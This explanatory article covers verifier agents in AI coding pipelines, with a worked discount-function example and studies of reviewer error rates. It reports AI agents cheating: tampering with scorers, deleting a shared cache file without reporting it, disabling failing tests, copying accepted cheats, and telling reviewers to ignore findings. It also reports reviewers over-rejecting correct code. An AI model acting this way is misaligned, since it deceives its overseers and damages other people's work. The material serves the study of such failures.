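# Verifier agents in multi-agent coding: specification reviewers, code reviewers and test-suite auditors

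## What a verifier agent is and how a coding pipeline uses one

A verifier agent is an AI agent that looks for faults in the work of another AI agent, called the author agent. In software development, that work is usually a change to a program, consisting of new code, its accompanying tests, or both. The verifier agent reads the change, may run it, and then either passes it or reports findings. Each finding identifies one fault, where it is in the code, and why it counts as a fault. The verifier agent leaves repairs and any other additions to the work to others.

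An author agent and a verifier agent are the same kind of system: a large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that can open files, run commands and act on the results until it judges the task done. They differ in their instructions and permissions. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 academic and industry studies of systems in which several agents produce code together. It describes the typical agent as a component driven by its prompt, with a defined role and responsibilities, and limits on its behaviour.

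### The path of a change

A change begins with a specification, or spec, a written set of separate requirements that the code must meet. It may be a long document or four lines in a ticket. The author agent reads the spec and the relevant parts of the codebase (all of the program's source code), then writes the new code and usually tests for it. A test is a small program that runs a piece of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. This comparison is called an assertion, and the test passes if it holds.

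The author agent then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others review before it joins the main version of the code. This starts automated checks called continuous integration (CI). A server builds the program, runs the tests and runs a linter, which scans source code for a fixed list of patterns, such as unused variables. If any required check fails, the pull request can't be merged. If the checks pass and the reviewers approve, a person or a program merges the change, and everyone else then builds on it.

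Verifier agents can work at several points along this path. The software engineer Osmani (2026), in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, recommends a permanent reviewer agent that starts automatically whenever an author agent completes a task. It can read files but not alter them, and its only tools are the linter, the tests and a security scanner. One reviewer serves three or four author agents, and the lead agent that hands out the tasks sees only work that the reviewer has passed. Checking can also start before any code exists. In one of Osmani's demonstrations, the lead agent rejects an author agent's plan for a new feature because the plan lacks a step to update the database. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how the team behind that coding agent has a second agent read each change before the pull request opens, followed by further layers of automated and human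 approval. The second agent works in a fresh context, meaning a new session without the author agent's conversation.

### An example: apply_discount

Suppose an online shop wants a function, `apply_discount(cart, code)`, that takes a customer's shopping cart and a discount code and returns the new total. The specification has four requirements:

1. Refuse expired codes.
2. Allow one use of a code per customer.
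3. Never take the total below zero.
4. Log each use.

The shop's programmers also have a rule against catching an error and discarding it. The rule covers all their code, so it isn't in this specification. The author agent delivers the following Python code.

```python
def apply_discount(cart, code, combine=False):
    discount = find_discount(code)
    if discount.expires < today():
        raise CodeRefused("expired")
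    if already_used(code, cart.customer):
        raise CodeRefused("already used")
    price = cart.total if combine else cart.full_price
    cart.total = price_calculator.subtract(price, discount)
    try:
        log_use(code, cart.customer)
    except LogError:
        pass
    return cart.total
```

The function looks up the code, rejects it if it has expired or the customer has already used it, subtracts the discount, writes a log entry and returns the total. Most of this is correct, but the function doesn't stop the total from going below zero. For example, a code worth 10 on a cart worth 4 gives a total of −6, which means the shop owes the customer money.

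The author agent has also added a `combine` option that nobody requested. When it is on, customers can apply a discount code to a total that an earlier code has already lowered. Allowing this is a commercial decision that the shop never made, and it makes a negative total easier to reach.

The lines near the end break the house rule. When an operation fails, a Python program raises an exception, which stops the work unless the code handles it. Here `except LogError: pass` catches the exception and does nothing. If the log isn't working, the sale goes through without a record and no one finds out.

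With the function come three tests.

```python
def test_valid_code_lowers_total():
    assert apply_discount(cart_of(50), "TEN_OFF") is not None

def test_expired_code_is_refused():
    pass

def test_discounted_total_is_correct():
    with patch.object(price_calculator, "subtract", return_value=40):
        assert apply_discount(cart_of(50), "TEN_OFF") == 40
```

The pull request shows all three tests passing, but none of them would fail if the price were wrong. `test_valid_code_lowers_total` asserts only that the function returns something other than `None`, Python's value for "nothing", so it would pass with a total of 60 or −6. `test_expired_code_is_refused` is empty, so it cannot fail. `test_discounted_total_is_correct` replaces the price calculator with a mock, a stand-in that returns a preset value during a test, so the real subtraction never runs. The test sets the mock to return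 40 and then asserts that the result is 40.

### The three roles

The specification reviewer checks for conformance, meaning that the code does everything the specification requires and adds nothing of substance beyond that. It needs the specification and the code side by side. For `apply_discount`, it should report the missing floor at zero and the unrequested `combine` option. The missing floor is hard to see from the code alone because there is no faulty line to point to.

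The code reviewer checks whether the code contains defects or breaks house standards. It can do much of this without the specification, since a crash or a security hole is a defect in any program, but it needs the standards. In this case, it should report the discarded exception.

The test-suite auditor checks whether the tests would fail if the code were wrong, so it can find problems even when the code is correct. It should report all three of the tests above: a hollow assertion (one that would still pass if the behaviour under test were wrong), a placeholder test (named and counted, but empty, skipped or unfinished), and a case of mock abuse, in which the mock replaces the behaviour the test is meant to check.

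The roles overlap somewhat. A code reviewer that knows how shops work might object to a negative total, and discarding the exception could also violate the requirement to log each use. A team could put all three questions to one agent, but they would still be separate questions, because the answer to one can be good while the answer to another is bad. If the author agent added the floor and deleted `combine`, the specification reviewer would have nothing to report on those two points, but the tests would be no better.

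### How a verifier agent differs from other checks

Many author agents reread their code, run their tests and correct what they find before they report a task complete. But they do so in the same conversation in which they made their mistakes, and an agent that overlooked a requirement such as the floor at zero while writing may overlook it again while rereading. A verifier agent is a separate agent with its own assignment, in which finding a fault counts as success.

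Linters, type checkers and test runs are deterministic gates, ordinary programs that block a change by a fixed rule. Osmani sets up these gates as hooks, small scripts that run the linter and the tests when an agent declares a task complete and send it back to work if either fails. In his demonstration, a hook catches a forgotten debugging statement. Gates take little compute and normally give the same result for the same code under the same conditions. A linter with the right rule would find the discarded exception in `apply_discount` every time. But no general-purpose linter has a rule that a shop's totals must stay above zero, and this change has already passed its tests. A verifier agent can read a requirement in plain English and compare it with the code, but its verdict is a judgement that may be wrong and may differ from one run to the next.

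Verifier agents are easy to confuse with reward models, which also assess another model's output. A reward model is used during training. The model being trained produces many attempts, the reward model scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward model usually outputs only a number, without giving a reason or identifying a line of code. A verifier agent examines one change in a working pipeline, and its findings apply only to that change. The same model could be used in both roles.

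A verifier agent partly replaces the human reviewer in the pipeline. According to Wang, people review each other's code to find problems before release and to spread an understanding of the codebase through the team. A verifier agent serves the first purpose directly but does much less for the second, because people learn nothing when one agent reports a problem and another fixes it. People can also be held accountable for their approvals in a way that software cannot.

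### Measuring a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can make two kinds of error, rejecting correct work (a false rejection) or passing faulty work (a false acceptance). The table gives invented results for a verifier that judged 100 changes, 20 of them faulty.

| | Faulty changes | Correct changes |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier rejects | 16 | 8 (false rejections) |
| Verifier passes | 4 (false acceptances) | 72 |

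This verifier falsely rejected 8 of the 80 correct changes (10%) and falsely accepted 4 of the 20 faulty ones (20%). Precision is the share of rejected changes that are faulty. The verifier rejected 24 changes, of which 16 were faulty, so its precision is 67%. Recall is the share of faulty changes that the verifier rejects, which here is 16 of 20, or 80%.

Precision depends heavily on how common faults are, so a figure measured in one setting may not hold in another. If the same verifier, with the same error rates, reviews 200 changes of which only 10 are faulty, it catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly rejects 19 of the 190 correct ones. Its precision drops to 8/27, about 30%. A better author agent can therefore lower a verifier's precision by producing fewer faulty changes.

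The table treats each change as either faulty or correct. For reviewers that report individual faults, each finding is counted separately. `apply_discount` and its tests contain six faults, three in the code and three in the tests. Suppose a verifier reports four findings: the missing floor, the discarded exception, the empty test, and a mistaken complaint that the function ignores expiry dates. Three of the four findings are real, so precision is 75%. The verifier found three of the six faults, so recall is 50%. Calculating recall requires a complete list of the faults, which hardly ever exists for real code, so researchers often plant known faults.

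### Why the role spread

Agents write code faster than people can read it. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported that it merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's daily chart, which shows around 1,000 merges on January weekdays, about 3,000 by late May and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. At ten minutes per change, human review of 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 625 people. These counts do not measure the size or value of the changes, and few organisations work at this scale. But Wang reports the same pressure on the smaller, separate codebase of Claude Code, where AI writes about 90% of the code, and calls line-by-line human review at that pace close to impossible.

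*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a survey of more ordinary companies by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. LeadDev questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed the survey. Half said that each developer now opens at least 25% more pull requests than before the team adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said that pull requests have grown in size. Code review capacity was named as the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software by 45%. Reviews had slowed down for 38% and sped up for 25%.

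In the same survey, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Kerner's wording does not distinguish an agent that rereads its own work from a second, independent session of the same product, so the figure is not a count of verifier agents in the strict sense. People still review the code too. Of those surveyed, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, and 74% said that they always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags. But the human review is often not thorough. When reviewing AI-generated code, 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. That last group would have approved `apply_discount` after seeing three passing tests.

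Rules have lagged behind practice. Only 14% of respondents to LeadDev's survey said that their organisations have clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and 24% said that theirs track no review metrics. LeadDev also asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in the finding that review is the bottleneck. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites measurements that support at least the direction of that finding, taken by the company Faros AI from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, developers merged considerably more pull requests, and code churn (roughly, the rewriting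 and deleting of recently written code) rose by 861%.

Volume explains why teams want help with review. Cheating rates help explain why they would also distrust an author agent that reports its task complete and its tests passing. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, includes a benchmark of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds results of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

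Cheating in this benchmark includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The estimated cheating rates are rough, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Small differences between neighbouring models therefore mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is far too large to be noise. The rates also come from test scenarios and may not carry over to everyday coding. If even the lowest rate, 0.8%, did carry over, agents would cheat in 240 of 30,000 daily changes.

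In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute also reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations, which measure what models can do. Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. According to the news outlet CyberScoop, the institute found that models failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, and that fewer than half called the rule-breaking wrong when a user challenged them. The study found no link between how capable a model was and how readily it cheated, so a team cannot expect a more capable model to cheat less.

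*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the experiments closest to a coding pipeline, 17 in all, run on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's submission. An author agent is in the same position when a pipeline's only check is the test run. Adding a reviewer did not remove the problem, because agents on a team can see one another's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did so after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. A verifier agent that stops a bad change protects the codebase from that change, but other author agents can still copy the rejected work if it stays in the shared record.

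## Checking code against its specification

Code conforms to its specification if it meets two conditions. First, every requirement must hold on every path through the code, including the paths the program takes when something fails. Second, every behaviour that a user, another program or the product's owner would notice must trace back to a requirement, or to something a requirement needs in order to work. The second condition applies only to matters of substance, because every specification leaves many small choices to the programmer. In `apply_discount`, it applies to the `combine` option, which changes what customers pay, but not to the variable name `price`.

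### Conformance, tests, bugs and style

Code can pass its tests and still violate its specification, because tests only sample a program's behaviour and the author agent often picks the samples. `apply_discount`, for example, passes all three of its tests but still produces a total of −6. Conforming code can also fail a test. If an old test expects a customer's second use of a discount code to succeed, but the specification now allows only one use, correct code fails and the test needs changing.

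Code can meet its specification and still contain serious bugs. Suppose `find_discount` inserts the customer's input directly into a database query, so that someone could type a command instead of a discount code and delete the shop's records. The code could still meet all four requirements, because none of them mentions security. The `combine` option is the reverse case, since it may work perfectly but nobody asked for it. *Spec-to-Code Compliance*, a set of instructions for coding agents from the security firm Trail of Bits, limits the check to places where the code and the specification disagree, and excludes bugs that neither mentions.

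Code can meet its specification and still be badly written. *Code Quality Reviewer Prompt Template* (董灵辛Dennis, 2026) describes a test case for Superpowers, an open-source review pipeline. The plan calls for two functions that print reports, one for users and one for administrators, and the second repeats the first one's formatting code line for line. The requirements describe only what the reports should look like, so a specification reviewer should pass the duplicated code, and the test checks that the quality reviewer objects to it.

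### The procedure

The reviewer first splits the specification into statements that are each true or false of the code. The four lines for `apply_discount` are nearly in that form already, although "Allow one use of a code per customer" contains two statements, that the function must refuse a second use and that something must record the first. A line such as "discounts should feel fair" can't be checked, and the reviewer should report it as a fault in the specification.

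Next, the reviewer finds the code that meets each statement. A function's name is weak evidence of what it does, so the reviewer has to read the function, what it calls and what calls it. Trail of Bits gives each requirement its own agent because this takes so much reading. A single agent with thirty requirements would have to track thirty call chains at once. According to Trail of Bits, it would really check only the first few and give the rest a merely plausible check, and the two would look the same in the transcript.

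The reviewer then marks each statement as met if the code does what it requires, missing if nothing in the code does, or misread if the code does something else instead. An author agent that allowed one use per shopping cart would have misread requirement 2. Trail of Bits also has a "partial" verdict for a requirement that holds on the usual paths through the code but fails on an untested one, and considers this usually the most serious item in a report. Another verdict covers code stricter than the document, because a later programmer could remove the extra limit without knowing that anything depended on it.

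The reviewer makes a second pass from the code back to the specification, because working through the requirements can't reveal code that no requirement covers. For each behaviour in the code, it looks for a requirement that calls for it, and if it finds none, it marks the behaviour as unrequested.

A verdict also needs evidence. The reviewer can cite a file and line to show that a requirement is met. When a requirement appears to be missing, Trail of Bits makes the agent list the searches it ran and their results, because the searches may have missed the relevant code. Two other agents then try to refute each reported mismatch, one by rereading the code and the other by rereading the document. If either succeeds, the workflow drops the finding. This rule should raise precision but lower recall somewhat, since a single mistaken refutation can discard a real fault.

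Suppose a reviewer applies this procedure to `apply_discount`. It can open the shop's price calculator but not `already_used`, which belongs to a separate accounts service. Its report would look like this, where line 1 is the `def` line.

| Item | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuse expired codes | Met | Lines 3–4 compare the expiry date with today's date and refuse the code before any price changes. |
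| 2. One use per customer | Cannot verify | Lines 5–6 refuse a repeat use, but `already_used` is outside the change. Does it read the log that line 10 writes? |
| 3. Total never below zero | Missing | Line 8 stores the result of `subtract` without a check, and `subtract` has no floor either: 4 − 10 gives −6. |
| 4. Log each use | Partial | Line 10 writes the entry. If that fails, lines 11–12 let the sale go through without one. |
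| `combine` option | Unrequested | Lines 1 and 7 let a code lower an already discounted total. No requirement mentions combining codes. |

The question about requirement 2 could be the most serious item. If `already_used` searches the log, a customer can reuse the same code for as long as the log is down, and the discarded exception breaks two requirements. The reviewer can't settle this from the change alone, but it can tell someone with access where to look.

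### What Superpowers tells its reviewer

Superpowers, by the programmer Jesse Vincent, is a collection of written procedures that a coding agent loads and follows. One agent, the controller, works through a plan, starting a fresh author agent for each task and a fresh reviewer when the author agent reports back. In the September 2026 version, Vincent's *subagent-driven-development skill (obra/superpowers)* has the controller give the reviewer the brief the author agent worked from, the author agent's report, and a file containing the diff (the lines added and removed, with some surrounding code). The reviewer also gets the project-wide constraints, copied word for word from the plan or the spec.

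The reviewer compares the diff with the brief and looks for requirements that the author agent skipped, misunderstood or falsely claimed to have met, and for features that nobody requested. If a requirement depends on unchanged code or on another task, the reviewer reports that it can't verify the requirement from the diff. The controller, which has the whole plan, must then resolve the issue before marking the task complete.

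The prompt's "Do Not Trust the Report" section tells the reviewer to treat the author agent's report as "unverified claims about the code". In `apply_discount`, for example, an author agent that forgot the floor at zero won't report the omission, and one that added `combine` on purpose will have a justification ready. A reviewer that relied on the report would overlook the missing floor and might excuse the addition of `combine`. Under Vincent's rules, a justification never lowers the severity of a finding, because it amounts to the author agent grading its own work.

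An earlier prompt included the line "The implementer finished suspiciously quickly" to encourage this scepticism, whether or not this was true. 董灵辛Dennis reproduces the edit that removed the line but kept the distrust.

The test results are the one part of the report that the reviewer largely takes on trust. It reruns a test only if reading the code raises a specific doubt. This saves time, but a reviewer working from the diff could miss test output that an author agent had made up. The pipeline therefore still needs a test run that the author agent doesn't control. In Nous Research's review instructions for its Hermes agent, by contrast, the reviewer builds the program, runs the tests and tries out the reported behaviour itself in the second round of review. From the third round on, it goes back to the original task and its acceptance criteria.

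Superpowers used to have two reviewers for each task, and the quality reviewer started only after the specification reviewer had passed the change. This order avoids tidying code that will then be deleted, such as the `combine` option. It also avoids adding a missing feature after the quality review, which might then have to be repeated. The quality reviewer's prompt also told it not to recheck whether the change met the specification.

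All of this depends on the controller following written instructions. According to a freeCodeCamp tutorial, agents running Superpowers often find reasons to skip the review to save tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. The tutorial presents a rival pipeline, Claude Forge, whose controller won't move on without the reviewer's signal. But that controller is also a language model following instructions, so the guarantee is weaker than an ordinary program would provide.

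### How the Superpowers reviews changed

Early in 2026, Superpowers also had agents review the specification and the plan before coding began. The *Spec Document Reviewer Prompt Template* told the agent to look for unfinished sections, contradictions and ambiguous requirements. Vincent's blog, Massively Parallel Procrastination (2026), reported in March that these reviewers were using tokens on trivia. A reviewer might complain, for example, that a section was less detailed than its neighbour, and force another round of revision. Reviewing a complex specification could use more tokens than writing it. The next release cut the maximum number of rounds from five to three and told the reviewers to flag only what would cause real problems during implementation (*github obra/superpowers v5.0.4*).

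Nine days later, Vincent removed the document reviewers. His team had compared plans written with and without the review loop, in five trials on each of five versions, and found identical quality scores. The loop caught three to five bugs per run, but according to Massively Parallel Procrastination, a quick read-through caught as many. Releasebot's *Jesse Vincent Release Notes* (2026), which collects the project's announcements, reports that the loop took about 25 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for a checklist that the writing agent applies to its own document. The trials did not score finished programs, and Superpowers kept its code reviews.

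Massively Parallel Procrastination's *Superpowers 6* (2026) describes how the code reviews changed in June, when Vincent had Anthropic's Fable model search for savings. Merging the specification reviewer and the quality reviewer into one agent that reads the diff once and gives two separate verdicts saved about 15% in time and cost on the project's test tasks. Preparing the diff in advance, instead of having reviewers assemble it, saved about 10%. Together with other changes, these saved roughly 50% of the running time and 60% of the tokens.

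The evidence that quality held up is weaker. The cheapest configuration passed two of three tests with planted defects. According to the experiment log, it failed the other because of variation between reviewers and an overly strict judge. The log also describes five trials in which reviewers received the diff without the task brief. All five gave confident verdicts on conformance, using the project-wide constraints as if they were the specification, and none reported that the brief was missing. Five trials are few, but the problem is easy to prevent, since an ordinary program can check that the brief exists before a specification reviewer starts.

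The June release also banned controllers from telling reviewers to ignore a particular finding or to rate it minor at most. The team had seen this happen in real runs, and the flawed code had shipped. In July, Superpowers limited repairs to five rounds per task and confined each repeat review to the fixes. According to Releasebot, one long session lost the limit from its instructions when the coding tool shortened its stored text, and the agents went through 18 rounds on a single task.

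### Spotify's judge

Many changes have no specification beyond the prompt that started them. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes agents that make changes across thousands of software components. Ordinary programs first format, build and test each change. A language model, which Spotify calls the judge, then compares the diff with the original prompt. Spotify added the judge because some agents did things nobody had requested, such as restructuring code or switching off unreliable tests. Builds and tests don't catch restructuring that leaves the code working, and switching off a failing test makes the test run more likely to pass.

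Over thousands of sessions, Spotify's judge vetoed about a quarter of the changes. The author agent corrected its work half the time, which left about one session in eight with an unresolved veto. The most common trigger was work outside the prompt's instructions. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge's accuracy when it published these figures, so they don't show how many vetoes were false rejections.

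### Agreeing in advance on what "done" means

A reviewer has little to check code against when the prompt is only one sentence. In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a three-agent system that addresses this. A planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests it. In the first version, the generator built one feature at a time. Before each feature, it proposed what it would build and how to verify success, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal. The two exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract", a list of testable behaviours that defined when the feature was done.

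In the main demonstration, the prompt was a single sentence asking for a program for making retro video games. The planner produced 16 features over ten rounds, and the contract for the third round alone had 27 criteria, all for the level editor. The evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would and reported whatever departed from the contract. It also scored the work on several scales, and the work went back if any score fell below the threshold.

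The evaluator performed poorly at first. It would find a real problem, then judge it unimportant and approve the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgements that a person would dispute and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds to get acceptable results. The three-agent system then produced a playable game, while a single agent with the same prompt produced one that did not respond to the player's input. The three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much. This was one run of each system, judged by the person who built them, and the planner and the contracts may have contributed as much as the evaluator.

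When a stronger model became available, Rajasekaran dropped the separate rounds and their contracts and ran the evaluator at the end of the build. It still found gaps in the next project, a music production program. Users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline, although the specification required it, and the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only for tasks beyond what the current model can do reliably on its own.

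Whether code conforms depends on which document the reviewer checks it against. The game maker's sound effects and shareable links conformed to the planner's specification, but the user's one-sentence prompt mentioned neither. A judge like Spotify's, which compares the code with the original prompt, could have called them unrequested. Two agents can agree on a precise definition of "done" that the user never wanted, so a person should at least approve the specification that the contracts are based on.

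### When the specification is at fault

Some gaps in a specification force a choice that only its owner can make. The specification for `apply_discount` doesn't say what happens when a customer enters a second code. Deleting the `combine` option would still pick an answer, because the function would start again from the full price and the second code would replace the first. A customer who entered the smaller discount last would then pay more. SpecCritic, a tool that uses a language model to look for faults in specifications, treats a specification as invalid if two competent engineers could build different things from it and each think they had complied. A reviewer can apply this test and describe the alternatives to the shop, which has to choose between them.

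Other gaps in a specification have only one sensible answer. For example, few specifications say that a program must not crash on an empty cart, but no shop would want it to crash. In trials for a September release of Superpowers, every author agent produced code with the same crash, on an input that the specification implied but never named. Reviewers could class such a crash as minor and let it through. According to Releasebot's notes, reviewers now judge unmentioned behaviour by what a reasonable user would expect, and list anything they declined to judge so that the controller can decide.

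Two requirements can also conflict. Suppose the shop added a fifth requirement, "Always deduct the full value of a code." With a code worth 10 and a cart worth 4, no program could obey that and also keep the total at or above zero. A reviewer can prove the conflict with this one example, and it should not report the author agent for breaking one of the two requirements. Whoever wrote the requirements should choose between them. How the agent presents the conflict matters too. Vincent's team tested Superpowers on a specification that assigned the keys Ctrl+K to two features. Version 7.0.1 found the clash in all eight runs but asked only which feature should have the keys. Version 7.0.2 set out the options and recommended one in all eight.

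However, one Superpowers session waited almost nine hours for a person to answer a question that the controller could have decided. Since August the controller has resolved most conflicts itself. It records each ruling with its reason and the consequences if it is wrong, and gives the user the full list at the end. It still stops for destructive operations, security-sensitive actions and a few other cases. Vincent makes the specification the binding authority, which works well when the plan contradicts it. When the specification contradicts itself, there is no higher document to consult, so the ruling is a guess that a person should look at early.

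Code can also meet the wording of a requirement and miss its purpose. If `apply_discount` wrote only "discount used" to the log after every sale, it would satisfy a requirement to log each use. But the shop presumably wanted the log to show who had used which code, and these entries wouldn't. A reviewer can report this with confidence if the specification gives the reason for the requirement. Otherwise it has to guess the reason and should present the finding as a question. The reason is therefore worth writing down at the start, and the agent that writes specifications in Superpowers now asks for it first if the user hasn't given one. In test conversations with version 7.0.2, the reason came out before any proposed solution in all 33 cases, up from 28 of 33 in the previous version.

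The hardest case is a specification that is clear, consistent and wrong. If the shop meant to allow one use of a discount code per order but wrote "per customer" by mistake, the reviewer will pass an implementation that turns away returning customers. It can catch such errors only when there is some visible sign of them. Trail of Bits treats a bug that conforms to the document as a finding against the document. Similarly, when a plan calls for a known defect, such as a test that asserts nothing, Superpowers requires the reviewer to report the defect and note that it comes from the plan. For less obvious errors, Superpowers has a fresh agent read the design as if it had to build the product and list what it would still need to ask. But the "per customer" mistake would raise no questions, because it reads like a sensible rule.

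More rigorous checking doesn't remove this limit. *From Helpful to Trustworthy* (Ayon, 2026) proposes that a verifier agent write its specifications in a formal language, so that an ordinary program can prove that the code meets them or produce a counterexample. An earlier system by Ayon wrote formal specifications for existing programs, and 67 of 72 passed such a checker. But when an agent derives the specification from the code, it can copy a mistake in the code into the specification, and the proof will then succeed despite the mistake. In the proposed design, the developer's one remaining task is to confirm that the specification captures what they intended.

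## How often specification checks reject correct code

Models can misjudge code even when the specification is clear. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how often they rejected correct short programs and accepted incorrect ones. In the first results, models rejected around half of the correct programs. A replication found a much lower rate, and also found that some of the programs treated as correct were wrong.

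### The original experiment

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave language models a written requirement and a short Python function, and asked whether the function met the requirement. The models couldn't run the code. The functions came in pairs, a correct reference version and a faulty one, from three public collections of programming exercises: HumanEval (164 pairs), MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems, 533) and QuixBugs (40). Showing a model both versions, one at a time, reveals whether it catches faults only because it rejects nearly everything.

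Five models judged the programs under three prompts. The verdict-only prompt asked for a yes or no, and the explain prompt also asked for a reason. The explain-and-fix prompt asked for a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table shows how often each model rejected correct programs under the verdict-only prompt and, after the arrow, under the explain-and-fix prompt.

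| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 73.2% | 35.9% → 87.9% | 35.0% → 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 34.1% | 34.7% → 39.6% | 25.0% → 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 36.0% | 58.5% → 62.3% | 40.0% → 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 84.1% | 74.7% → 88.2% | 52.5% → 77.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% → 48.8% | 60.9% → 74.3% | 40.0% → 62.5% |

The longer prompt raised false rejection in all fifteen cases, from an average of 41.9% to 60.7%, while false acceptance fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. For GPT-4o on MBPP, it removed nearly all of the 19 false acceptances but raised false rejections from 184 to 451. The explain prompt usually had a similar effect. One exception was Mistral on HumanEval, where false rejection fell to 31.1% and false acceptance more than doubled to 14.6%.

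Jin and Chen also sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half (48.2%) were claims of an error in the program's logic, often with no example of an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the specification. A reviewer might, for example, reject `apply_discount` because it doesn't check that the customer is logged in. A further 13.2% were claims of a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" in place of "at most", and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the specification. Complaints about speed or style were rare, so telling a reviewer to ignore style would have prevented few of these errors.

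The models' explanations sometimes contradicted their verdicts. In 93% of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, it rejected a program and then described it as correct. Gemini usually did the reverse, accepting a program and then describing a fault in it.

### Errors in the answer key

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the experiment with the same programs and prompts, and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. The reviewers were six newer models from six companies: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, GLM 5.3 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Farrag also audited the labels that mark each program as correct or faulty.

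The audit found that the released checking code for MBPP never tested anything. For each task, it defined a function containing three assertions but never called it. Every program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 faulty ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, none of the faulty programs passed, and 26 of the 533 reference programs failed. The mistake doesn't change the rejection rates in the table above, because the labels came from the datasets, not these tests. It does affect a filter that Jin and Chen built to correct false rejections, because the filter relies on the tests.

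Other problems did affect the rates. The 533 MBPP pairs cover only 91 tasks, so one bad reference program could count against a model several times. More than half of the distinct faulty MBPP programs didn't compile, mostly because of broken indentation, which the prompt told models to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of them matched a reference program with no known defect. A model that followed the prompt and accepted one of these programs was marked wrong.

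Farrag ran each program against the strongest public tests available and kept the 1,036 whose labels agreed with the results, 424 labelled correct and 612 labelled faulty. A further search, mostly among programs that the models had rejected, found that 79 of the 424 "correct" programs, nearly one in five, fail on inputs their requirements allow. One of them should return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Many of the others were Java translations that failed on very large or negative numbers.

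A systematic check of the rejected programs confirmed 39 new defects. In 29 of those cases, a model had named the defect when it rejected the program, but the original scoring counted these as false rejections.

### The corrected rates

The next table shows how the average false-rejection rate changes with the models and the labels. The last row uses adjudicated labels, which leave out the programs that proved defective and restore some that the tests had wrongly excluded.

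| Models and labels | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

On the audited programs, the false rejection rate was 5.4 percentage points higher with the explain-and-fix prompt than with the verdict-only prompt (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7). Before the main run, Farrag had set five points as the smallest rise that would justify switching prompts, and the interval includes values above and below that threshold. With adjudicated labels, the rise was only 2.2 points. The false acceptance rate was nearly the same for both prompts, at 1.0% for verdict-only and 0.8% for explain-and-fix.

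All six newer models also rejected more correct programs under the longer prompt, so the effect that Jin and Chen reported is real. With the original scoring, the longer prompt multiplied false rejections by 1.37 for the newer models and 1.45 for the older ones. The effect is much smaller in absolute terms for the newer models because they started from a lower false rejection rate.

Bad labels can't explain the whole gap between the two studies, because the newer models also had a far lower rejection rate on the original labels (20.3% against 60.7%). Better models are the obvious explanation, but the sampling settings and system prompt also changed, and Farrag could not separate their effects. A comparison within one product line supports the better-models explanation. On the audited programs, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs under the explain-and-fix prompt, while the smaller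 Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

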